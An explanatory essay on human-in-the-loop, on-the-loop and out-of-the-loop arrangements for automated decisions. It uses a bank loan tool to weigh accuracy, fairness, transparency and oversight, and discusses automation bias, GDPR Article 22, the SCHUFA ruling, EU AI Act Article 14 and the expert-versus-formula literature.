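# Human-in-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop AI: accuracy, fairness, transparency and oversight

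## What it means for a human to be in, on or out of the loop

Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop are three ways of dividing work between an automated system and the people responsible for it. A human in the loop takes part in each cycle of the system's work by labelling, correcting or approving. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in. When the human is out of the loop, also called full automation, nobody approves or watches the system's individual decisions.

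Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI*, illustrate human-in-the-loop with a physician who reviews an AI system's suggested diagnoses and decides the treatment, human-on-the-loop with an operator who monitors a self-driving vehicle remotely and takes over only in an emergency, and human-out-of-the-loop with a stretch of car assembly line that runs without people. They also list human-in-command, a role for people who decide when and how to use a system, such as a regulator who writes rules for AI in hospitals. People in command may never see an individual decision, so they can govern systems that use any of the other three arrangements.

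The choice often depends on the pace and difficulty of the work. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, point out that human input at every step helps where conditions are uncertain or data are scarce, but it can slow the system down. One supervisor on the loop can oversee several assembly robots, but must keep track of what they are all doing. People are out of the loop by necessity when they cannot react in time, as when a car brakes by itself to avoid a collision.

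### The same tool at different stages

When a bank builds a tool to screen loan applications, its managers first decide which loans the tool will handle, which facts about an applicant it may use and how much risk the bank will accept. These decisions put the managers in command. The bank then needs labelled examples to train the tool. Annotators, the people who label, rank or correct data, go through old loan files and decide, for example, whether a borrower who repaid in full but seven months late defaulted. The tool is trained on thousands of these decisions. Staff then test it on files that were not used in training. If they find that it treats seasonal farm income as unemployment, they correct the results and train it again. The annotators and staff are in the loop during training and testing.

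Once the tool goes into use, the bank has to choose again. A loan officer may act as a reviewer, who sees every recommendation and accepts or changes it before it takes effect. The tool may instead issue decisions itself while a supervisor monitors the approval rate and can suspend the tool. Or it may issue decisions that nobody checks until the next annual figures on unpaid loans. A bank that chose this last option could still advertise its tool as human-in-the-loop by pointing to the annotators, although no employee reads an applicant's file before the applicant receives a refusal.

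Researchers disagree about which stages of a system's life the loop covers. Methnani and colleagues include the system's whole life, so they count experts who supply knowledge while an algorithm is learning. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) leaves out training and development and counts only people who act while the system is running. The difference matters for evidence, because an experiment in which annotators improved a model does not prove that a loan officer improves its decisions.

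### Four goods, and the ways a decision can go wrong

Arguments about whether people should be in, on or out of the loop appeal to four goods. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, and Kowald and colleagues pair it with robustness, the ability to keep working in unexpected circumstances. Fairness is the absence of bias that disadvantages some people. One sign of unfairness is a disparity, a difference between groups in how often they receive a decision or suffer an error. Transparency means that people can understand the system and get an explanation of its decisions. Oversight means that people can observe the system, interpret what it does and intervene.

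A single accuracy figure covers two kinds of error. If the tool flags and refuses applicants it predicts will default, a false positive is a flagged applicant who would have repaid, and a false negative is an accepted applicant who defaults. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 1,000 people apply and 100 of them would default. The tool flags 120 people, 70 of them correctly, so it makes 50 false positives and 30 false negatives and gets 920 cases right. Its accuracy is 92%, only two percentage points higher than lending to everybody. A stricter setting would catch some of the 30 missed defaulters but refuse more applicants who would have repaid. Most of the harm from those refusals falls on applicants, while the bank bears most of the losses from missed defaulters.

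With the same figures, a system can be accurate but unfair. If the applicants come from two groups of equal size and default rate, and 25 of the 50 false positives fall in each, creditworthy people in both groups run the same risk of a mistaken refusal. If 40 fall in one group and 10 in the other, a creditworthy member of the first is four times as likely to be refused by mistake, and accuracy is still 92%. Obeying the law does not remove the problem. Methnani and colleagues cite the report on an investigation of the Apple Card, a credit card, for the finding that credit scores perpetuate inequality even when they are calculated lawfully.

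Transparency may reduce accuracy if a rule simple enough for an applicant to follow predicts worse than a complicated one. Oversight can raise or lower accuracy through overrides, which are reviewers' decisions to replace the system's output with another. An officer who overrides 20 of the tool's 120 refusals raises accuracy only if more than 10 of those 20 people would have repaid. The same overrides may narrow or widen a disparity, depending on whom the officer favours.

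Some reviewers almost never override the tool. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it deserves, and it leads to two types of error. An officer makes an error of commission by refusing a loan on the tool's recommendation, although payslips in the file show income that the tool misread. An officer makes an error of omission by letting a forged employer's letter through because the tool raised no alarm. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an experiment that Mosier and colleagues published in 1992, in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. The wrong engine was shut down by 75% of these pilots and by 25% of those using a traditional checklist. Only the 50-point difference is attributable to the automation.

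Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when people do not look at contrary evidence within easy reach, and strong when they see it and follow the machine anyway. Both forms require that such evidence exists and that people have a realistic chance to use it. An officer with twenty seconds per file might therefore be working under impossible conditions rather than showing automation bias. People also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, when they discount advice from a system that outperforms them. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) treat both tendencies as trust that does not match what the system can do.

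### Where the terms come from

The word "loop" may come from control theory, where a system repeatedly measures its own state, compares it with a target and adjusts, as a thermostat does. Engineers had to decide how much of that cycle to leave to people. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) addresses this question for remotely controlled underwater vehicles, using a scale of ten levels. Shneiderman (2020) reprints and criticises the scale in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. Its levels, which correspond only approximately to the modern terms "in", "on" and "out of the loop", are as follows.

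| Level | What the computer does | Nearest modern term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | No automation |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | In the loop |
| 3 | Cuts the options down to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Proposes one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its proposal once the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop |
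| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards | On the loop |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request | Between on and out |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to | Between on and out |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Out of the loop |

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why operators find it hard to work in the upper half of such a scale. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about process plants and flight decks. Designers who think operators unreliable try to eliminate them, but leave them the tasks the designers cannot work out how to automate, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Operators who only watch lose the skill they need to take over. They also lack a feel for the current state of the plant, which manual operators might build up by arriving a quarter to half an hour before their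 shift. They cannot watch well either, since vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens.

The most serious irony Bainbridge described is that the operator must judge which of the computer's decisions to accept, even though the computer is there because it decides better than the operator. The monitor, Bainbridge wrote, "has been given an impossible task". Operators could check the details only if the computer decided slowly enough and used methods they could follow, even if those methods were technically inferior. This is an early statement of the conflict between oversight and accuracy. Some of it does not apply to office work, since a loan officer does not have to steady a chemical process in seconds. But the difficulty of judging a tool that decides better does apply,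 at least where the officer has only the same data as the tool.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, applied the scale separately to four stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The loan tool might gather and analyse records without human help, leave the choice to an officer and then pay out the money automatically, so no single level could describe it. According to *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), this scheme helps designers decide what to automate but largely treats the person's role as whatever work is not automated.

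Shneiderman's more basic objection is to the assumption behind such scales that more automation must mean less human control. Shneiderman treats the two as separate dimensions. A modern camera, for example, is highly automated, but its owner still feels in charge of it. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had a great deal of automation and very little control, because the plane had flight-control software that the manual did not mention and that they had not learned to override. Shneiderman accepts that some devices, such as airbags, have to work too fast for any human control.

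People debating weapons policy began to describe human control in terms of a loop. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted armed robots into those that use force only on a human command (human in the loop), those that an operator can override (on the loop) and those that act with no human input (out of the loop). Human Rights Watch (2013) also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human was technically on the loop but supervised it too little to matter. Machine-learning researchers adopted "human in the loop" to describe people who help an algorithm to learn, and European law now requires human oversight of some automated decisions.

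### What the machine asks the human

Because people use these terms in so many ways, Chiodo and colleagues set out to define the arrangements mathematically. They treat the person as the oracle in an oracle machine, a concept from computability theory, the study of which problems a machine can solve. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. The person need not be wise or even consistent, but the designers cannot predict the answers and have to design the program to handle them. A person is in the loop if the program makes at least one "real query", roughly a question whose answer changes the set of outputs still possible; the power to stop the machine does not count.

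In *trivial monitoring*, the machine sends no real queries to a person. The person can only halt it, so its output does not depend on them (in mathematical terms, the machine computes a total function). In *endpoint action*, the machine works alone, sends exactly one real query to a person and outputs the answer (a many-one reduction). In *involved interaction*, it sends more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and continues computing between the answers (a Turing reduction). Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a route planner. The driver may accept or reject a single route, or choose among several. The driver may also say "I want to visit my sibling", answer a series of questions about dates, luggage and passengers, each depending on the last, and end up with advice to take the train.

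The formalism is limited as a description of people. Twenty fixed yes-or-no questions are mathematically equivalent to one choice from a list of about a million options, but only the questions are useful to a driver.

If a loan officer signs off every decision the tool makes but can only release a refusal or hold it back, the officer's role is trivial monitoring, which Chiodo and colleagues equate with a weak form of human-on-the-loop, though it might ordinarily be called human-in-the-loop. An officer who can turn the refusal into a loan performs an endpoint action. If the tool requests input during its assessment on whether a gap in employment was parental leave, and then on what income to assume for those months, the interaction is involved.

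A system's design on paper also does not settle which set-up it has. SCHUFA, a German company, supplied credit scores to banks, and the banks decided whom to lend to, which appeared to be an endpoint action. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union found that the banks relied so heavily on the scores that the scoring amounted to a solely automated decision. Chiodo and colleagues read this as a slip back into trivial monitoring, because a line of code could replace a bank that accepts everyone above a threshold and refuses everyone below it. Human review of this sort, which exists on paper but does not change outcomes, is nominal oversight.

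Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because a reviewer cannot simply approve when a question has no yes-or-no answer. They concede that it makes responsibility harder to assign, even though it makes decisions easier to explain. They base their preference on theory and case studies of failures, and did not measure how the set-ups compare in use.

### Where the positions divide

Some writers argue that a person should review every decision that has serious consequences for someone. Others argue that people should leave the loop wherever the system does better without them. Still others want to ration human attention. One proposal is deferral, in which the system decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. Another is to have people audit and govern the system as a whole rather than review individual decisions.

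Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how much annotators and testers improve a system and how much their mistakes and prejudices distort it. Other factual questions are whether a reviewer makes decisions more accurate, fairer, or easier for the applicant to understand and challenge, and whether humans can keep up with systems that work faster than they do and, on a growing number of tasks, better. People also disagree about whether a refused applicant is owed a decision by a human even when the machine would make fewer mistakes, which is a question of value that no experiment will answer.

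## The case for keeping a human in every consequential decision

People who hold this view want a human to review any decision that could seriously harm someone, such as a refused loan, a rejected job application or a prison sentence. They give five reasons. People know things about a case that are missing from the data. They also notice when a case is one the system's designers did not anticipate. Someone facing a judgment deserves a hearing from a person who can understand and respond. Someone must be answerable for the decision. People accept decisions more readily when a human made them.

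Only the reasons about knowledge and unusual cases assume that human review improves decisions, so only they would fail if reviewers made decisions worse. The reasons about a hearing and answerability concern what an institution owes the people it judges. The reason about acceptance depends on public attitudes, which researchers can measure but may have little to do with accuracy. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), a study of European law, calls human involvement in AI decisions "a normative and political choice", which societies might still make even if machines could do all the supervising.

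### Facts outside the file and cases outside the design

Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a student who keeps doing badly in exams. Rigid marking would penalise the student, but a teacher who talks to them may discover an undiagnosed learning disability, or siblings who need looking after at home, and can then extend deadlines or arrange tutoring. Similarly, suppose a loan applicant's income halved two years ago while they nursed a dying parent, and they have since gone back to full-time work. The bank's loan tool has a record of the bad year but not the reason for it, which an officer can learn by telephoning the applicant.

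The argument depends on that telephone call, because an officer who reads only the file the tool has processed brings no extra facts. A critic could also reply that anything officers regularly learn by telephone should be on the application form, where the tool could use it. Supporters can answer that no form anticipates every misfortune, and that some misfortunes are too rare for the tool to learn what they mean. But this answer supports human review of unusual cases more than of routine ones.

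Somebody then has to recognise the unusual cases. A tool trained on salaried borrowers will still produce a score for a fisherman whose boat sank last month, and the score may look like any other. A loan officer might see that last year's earnings are no guide. But people can catch cases unlike the tool's training data only if those cases also look unusual to them, and a new kind of forged payslip may look ordinary.

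Corrêa and colleagues describe how this argument is used in border control. AI systems analyse airline passenger records to pick out possible criminals, and police officers review the results before deciding whom to investigate. The systems produce only probabilities, and one official justification for the review is that officers can counterbalance the systems' bias. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that officers may rely too much on the system, or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it. The extra safeguard still seems preferable to them, at least from a regulator's point of view. They also accept that machines are better at supervision where the volume of information and the accuracy required far exceed human ability, as in monitoring electricity distribution.

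### A hearing, and someone to answer for the decision

In the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a formal letter on Catholic teaching, Pope Leo XIV warns against fully delegating decisions about jobs, credit and public services to systems that lack mercy and the hope that people can change. His concern about change applies to the loan tool, which predicts what applicants will do from what earlier borrowers did. A loan officer can give an applicant a second chance, but a bank might have good reason to limit that freedom, because another applicant with the same history may meet a less forgiving officer.

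On this view, a hearing has value even when it doesn't change the result. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI scientists on 30 October 2026, Leo XIV (2026) repeated the encyclical's statement that AI systems have no body, feel no joy or pain and do not know from the inside what work or responsibility means. A critic could point out that a chatbot can listen at any hour and answer every point an applicant makes, perhaps more patiently than an officer with a queue. The disagreement is about whether understanding hardship requires the ability to suffer it, and an applicant who mainly wants their points answered may not care whether it does.

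The argument that people deserve a hearing does not require a human to review every decision either. Applicants who get their loans have nothing to complain about. A right to appeal to a human would serve most applicants who do have a complaint, although it would miss those who do not know about it or have no time to use it. Because the person hearing the appeal must be free to change the decision, figures showing that reviewers almost never change a refusal would weaken this argument, though figures on accuracy would not.

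Human review also matters for accountability, because no court can hold a machine liable. Corrêa and colleagues explain that liability exists to compensate victims and deter wrongdoing, and that so far only humans can make amends or fear the consequences. If a doctor reviews and confirms an AI system's diagnosis, the patient has someone to hold to account. David Kirchhoffer, who directs the Queensland Bioethics Centre, told OSV News that people risk giving up their moral responsibility to AI or having it taken from them. He wants human oversight built into all AI, especially at key decision points, and wants the people who exercise that oversight to bear moral responsibility. Leo XIV objects to legal personhood for AI on similar grounds, saying it would leave those who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity", in the English version quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists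 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*.

But a bank can pay compensation whether or not an officer looked at the file, just as a carmaker can pay for a faulty airbag. The law can also deter the managers who chose the tool. Having a reviewer also provides a named person who can explain why a particular applicant was refused a loan. Blaming that person is fair only if they had the time and authority to decide otherwise. An officer who must sign hundreds of refusals a day may end up taking the blame for the tool's mistakes. The deterrence argument also depends on a factual prediction, that reviewers who fear blame will take more care.

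A more practical argument is that people may be more willing to accept decisions that a human has reviewed. Refused applicants may be less likely to fight a decision they regard as legitimate, and a public that distrusts automated decisions may reject useful systems. Researchers have run experiments on whether people prefer reviewed decisions, and preferences may shift as people get used to machines. Acceptance is also the only aim that nominal oversight could achieve, at least for a while, since an applicant only has to believe that a human decided. Anyone who objects to that deception must care about something besides acceptance, such as the applicant's right to a real hearing.

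### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, makes part of this position law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

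Organisations can still fully automate such decisions when this is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A bank that qualifies for one of these two exceptions can refuse applicants automatically and involve a human only for those who ask. In practice, Article 22 works as a right of appeal. It fits the arguments about being heard and answerability better than the arguments about catching mistakes, because applicants can use it without first showing that the machine was wrong.

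Because of the word "solely", nominal human oversight looked like an easy way around the rule. The Court of Justice made this harder with its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and an outline of its method, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. An administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice whether the score itself could count as a decision.

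The judges ruled that the score itself counts as a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had reported that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The judges were also concerned that, if only the lender's refusal counted, applicants could demand an explanation from the lender, which generally did not know how the score was calculated, but not from the company that did. Their reasoning did not depend on whether OQ's score was accurate. They set no figure for "strongly", so a lender that departs from the score in, say, one case out of ten cannot be sure whether the ruling covers it.

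Corrêa and colleagues interpret the court's rulings in SCHUFA and an earlier case on airline passenger records as holding that meaningful human intervention makes automated decisions fairer.

### What Article 14 asks of reviewers

The EU's AI Act, published in 2024, describes in more detail what a person overseeing a machine must be able to do, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring for loans, CV-sorting software and exam-scoring systems among the high-risk uses. The Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025).

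Article 14 obliges the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and override the output or stop the system. Article 26 obliges the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and authority.

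None of this requires a person to approve each decision. A supervisor on the loop who understands the loan tool, monitors its results, and can reverse its refusals or suspend it might satisfy Article 14. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, except in policing, migration and border control where this would be disproportionate under the law.

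Article 14 also requires providers to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only psychological bias the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU rule to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They found little in the drafting history to explain the choice. The final preamble does not repeat the European Parliament's earlier warning that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, and that a human in the loop is not a feasible corrective in every case.

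Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the provider is the right organisation to bear the duty. The provider controls the system's design, interface and instructions, but automation bias also arises from reviewers' tiredness and heavy workloads, which the deployer has more control over. A provider might treat a warning in the manual as enough to meet the duty. Regulators would also struggle to prove a breach, because they cannot tell from a single decision whether a reviewer deferred too readily, and in many cases nobody can establish what the right decision was.

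The warning could also lead reviewers to override the system too often. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers may have an incentive to encourage this, for example by designing systems that label their own output as uncertain. Deployers and the people whose cases the reviewers got wrong would bear the consequences. Laux and Ruschemeier think the law could be read as tolerating such mistakes to keep humans in charge of decisions.

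The Act's stated purpose does not fit that reading well. Corrêa and colleagues point out that Article 14 says oversight should aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and does not mention human autonomy. If that is the test, requiring reviewers is justified only if they prevent harm. Evidence that they fail to do so would count against the rule, as would the doubts of critics such as Ben Green about whether the law can make oversight meaningful.

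As of December 2026, the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include credit scoring and recruitment. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems and dismisses the amendment as a largely cosmetic way for Brussels to buy time.

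### Statements from the Vatican and Downing Street

In the same October address, Leo XIV said that certain decisions must never be delegated, and that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human oversight. A reviewer who only signs off on decisions would not meet that standard. Leo XIV recalled Pope Francis's statement to the G7 in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and urged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. The Pope also warned that people entered in a border-control database risk being reduced to a piece of data.

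The address leaves some room for interpretation. "Never delegated" suggests that a person makes each decision, while "subject to oversight" might allow a person to supervise a system that makes them. Leo XIV accepted that control may reduce performance, and said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately predict or control.

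On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), his main worry was AI that improves itself without human direction. He wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Its first proposed guardrail is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. That describes a human on the loop, so a bank could meet this requirement without anyone reading applicants' files.

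## The case for taking the human out

The opposing position is that an institution should let a system decide alone wherever it makes better decisions than the staff. A reviewer who can change the system's output may bring back the mistakes the institution wanted to avoid. Supporters rely mainly on a century of comparisons between experts and formulas, but they also make arguments about equal treatment, inspection, speed and tampering.

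### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an expert or a statistical rule better predicts human behaviour. A statistical rule uses a fixed procedure to make predictions from how often similar people did something in the past. Meehl called an expert's informal judgement "clinical prediction". He limited the comparison to questions with a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend after release, and required that the expert and the rule have the same data. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, sums up Meehl's answer as the claim that the statistical rule would never do worse than the expert.

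The earliest study Meehl found dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as their age and whether they had ever held a job, scored each fact 0 or 1 and added up the points. He compared the totals with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men who had come before the parole board. The first psychiatrist was right about 85% of the men they expected to keep to their parole and 30% of those they expected to break it. The second was right about 80% and 51%, and Burgess's totals were right about 86% and 51%. The totals only matched the better psychiatrist on each type of prediction, but neither psychiatrist did as well as the totals on both. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the totals gave a prediction for every man.

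Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) combined 136 such comparisons in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*. The mechanical method did substantially better in 46% of them, the experts did substantially better in 6%, and the two performed about equally in the other 48%. Recht reports a similar result from a 2006 meta-analysis of 48 predictions, in which 52% favoured statistics and 10% favoured the experts. Ties also support the case for automation, because a formula costs less than an expert.

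Recht thinks the result follows almost by definition once both sides agree to judge predictions by their average score. Suppose 100 past applicants had identical loan files and 20 of them defaulted. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), so lower is better. If a fraction *q* of these applicants default, forecasting *p* for each scores *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² on average, which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Forecasting 20% for everyone therefore scores 0.16. An officer who says 10% for half of them and 30% for the other half, for reasons unrelated to who defaults, scores 0.17. The officer can beat 0.16 only by using information outside the file to tell future defaulters from the rest.

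Meehl considered experts who do have such information. A table might show that a certain professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg will predict otherwise. A loan officer who telephones an applicant is looking for similar facts that would change the prediction. Meehl proposed keeping a record of how often experts are right when they say that a case is different, and ignoring them if they still do worse than the table.

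The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that people override machines too often, and on the basis of biased and noisy impressions. Relihan, in *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?*, reports a 2018 talk in which Kahneman imagined a bank whose machine approves loans. An employee could step in after noticing that an approved applicant had been arrested for fraud, but Kahneman thought such cases were rare. He would combine people and machines only if "machines have the last word", except in emergencies.

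The evidence for algorithms has limits. Meehl thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions and for making some of the observations that supply the data. Recht notes that the range of usable data has grown since then, because language models can now process detailed medical records. But some outcomes remain hard to predict by any method. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that algorithms had rated as low risk more than half of the people who later went to hospital for self-harm or died by suicide. The algorithms were no better than older risk scales. In *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein concedes that even when algorithms do better, they are "usually not spectacularly superior".

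### Different officers, different answers

The officer who wavered between 10% and 30% lost points through inconsistency alone. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) calls this inconsistency "noise", meaning unwanted variation in judgements that should be identical. Bias, in the book's statistical sense, is the average error. A bank whose officers all overestimate the risk of lending to farmers is biased. If some officers overestimate the risk and others underestimate it, the bank is noisy, and individual farmers are misjudged even if the errors cancel out on average.

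*How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, describes several sources of noise. Some officers are stricter overall than others (level noise). Some react differently to particular cases, perhaps because one distrusts freelancers and another restaurants (pattern noise). The same officer may also decide the same file differently on another day (occasion noise), as radiologists sometimes do with the same mammogram.

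An organisation can measure noise by comparing several employees' judgments of the same case, even if it doesn't know the right answer. When an insurance company did this, the median difference between the prices its underwriters set for identical policies was 55%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The ironically quiet threat plaguing organizations*. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Olivier Sibony describes an investment firm whose analysts all valued one company from the same accounts. Any two valuations differed by 44% on average, and the firm's leaders had not known the gap was so large.

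Accuracy figures can hide inconsistency between decision-makers. Suppose two loan officers review the same 100 files and each gets 10 wrong, with no errors in common. Both are 90% accurate, so their manager may think them interchangeable. Yet they disagree about 20 files, and whether those 20 applicants get a loan depends on which officer decides. A rule that also got 10 files wrong would be no more accurate, but the outcome would not depend on who handled the file. *Governing by Algorithm?* (Sunstein, 2022) therefore presents removing such inconsistency, or noise, as a protection against unequal treatment as well as a way to reduce errors.

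The same example can help the other side. The officers' disagreement tells the bank which 20 files need another look. If a third officer errs on 10 files that the first two got right, a majority vote of the three decides all 100 correctly. Sibony himself recommends pooling independent judgements as one way to reduce noise. In practice officers share training and prejudices, so their mistakes would overlap, and the bank would have to pay three people to read every file. But a rule run twice on the same file gives the same answer, and so its 10 mistakes produce no such warning. (Some AI systems, including chatbots that choose their words partly at random, can give two answers to one question, and the noise argument does not cover them unless their operators switch the randomness off.)

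### Running the decision again

Transparency can also be an argument for automation, though critics usually count it against machines. *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) starts from the difficulty of proving that a person has discriminated. Managers may lie about why they rejected someone, or may not know, because people often make up their reasons afterwards without realising it. In one experiment, researchers sent employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious CVs that differed only in the name, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. This is strong evidence of discrimination in general, but it doesn't show which rejected applicant would have got a call under another name.

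An investigator can test how a fact affects an algorithm's result by changing that fact and running the algorithm again. *Who decides?* (Camner McKay, 2025) reprints the risk score that Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013 for defendants awaiting trial, which has 12 yes-or-no questions and can be calculated by hand. Take a defendant who faces a serious felony charge (1 point) while another case is pending (7), and who has an earlier failure to appear in court (2), earlier misdemeanour convictions (2) and no verified local address for the past year (2). The total is 14, which counts as high risk. With a verified local address and everything else the same, the total is 12, which counts as moderate risk, and from June 2011 state law recommended releasing moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The judge still made the decision, and an investigator cannot rerun a judge's decision with one fact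 changed.

Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can work out what a modern algorithm will do from its code alone, but an investigator can still use this method to test it on thousands of altered files. They distinguish the "screener", which scores applicants, from the "trainer", the procedure that builds the screener out of past cases. An investigator can also examine the three choices through which discrimination could have entered the system: what outcome the designers told the trainer to predict, which facts they supplied and which past cases they used.

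All this requires access, so Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make companies store the training data and every other component for examination. They warn that discrimination could otherwise become even harder to detect. SCHUFA's refusal to explain OQ's credit score shows how a trade secret can block such an inquiry. Even with access, changing one fact at a time can miss indirect discrimination. If a tool never receives an applicant's sex but marks down career breaks, switching the sex in the file will change nothing, though women may still lose more points. To detect this, the investigator would have to compare the results for whole groups.

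### When there is no time to ask

Some decisions leave people too little time. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which orders the pilots to climb, descend or otherwise adjust their path when another aircraft comes too close. Under international rules, pilots should respond to the first order within about five seconds. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, published in 2021 by Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organisation, examined 1,176 orders from a year of European radar recordings. According to Airbus's account of the study, crews responded correctly to 58.7% of orders. In another 29.8% of cases they adjusted their path too little, and in the rest they did nothing, overreacted or did the opposite. Crews responded correctly to only 33.7% of orders to climb or descend. Airbus has connected TCAS to the autopilot on some aircraft so that the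 plane carries out the order itself, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research body, has studied doing the same for other aircraft types.

Hard turns can make fighter pilots lose consciousness, leaving them unable to respond. The US Air Force's F-16s have a system that automatically pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 12 pilots since September 2014, while *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives a figure of 13. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override the system, so a conscious pilot is still on the loop.

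Road accidents provide much larger samples. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a study by carmakers and the US government, linked equipment records to police reports on 7.7 million vehicles in crashes. Cars with automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often than cars without it. The study also allows a rough comparison between warning drivers who drift off the road and steering for them. Cars that only warned the driver showed no significant reduction in such crashes, while cars that could also steer back into the lane had 5.3% fewer. The researchers knew which systems each car had, but not whether they were switched on.

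Speed justifies automation only where delay is dangerous and the designers can decide the right response in advance. A loan application can wait a few hours. Deciding in seconds might be cheaper and more convenient for the bank, but an applicant might happily wait a day for a more careful decision.

### Fewer people who can tamper

Anyone who can edit a file or override a decision may do so improperly in return for a bribe, under pressure from a manager or as a favour to a relative. In an invented example, a bank has 40 loan officers, each with a 1% chance of improperly altering a decision in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 33%. If an automated tool replaces them and only three engineers can change it, each as likely to misbehave, the chance is about 3%.

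But automation also makes tampering potentially much worse, even as it makes it less likely, because a dishonest engineer can corrupt every file rather than only those a single officer handles. The best protection may be the inspection that Kleinberg and colleagues propose, in which an outside auditor with the same data trains a second version of the model and checks whether it predicts significantly better. This could expose a hidden instruction that lowers every woman's score, for example. Human overrides would bring back some of the ambiguity, though a log could record where they occurred.

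### Who stays, and what happens when the rule is wrong

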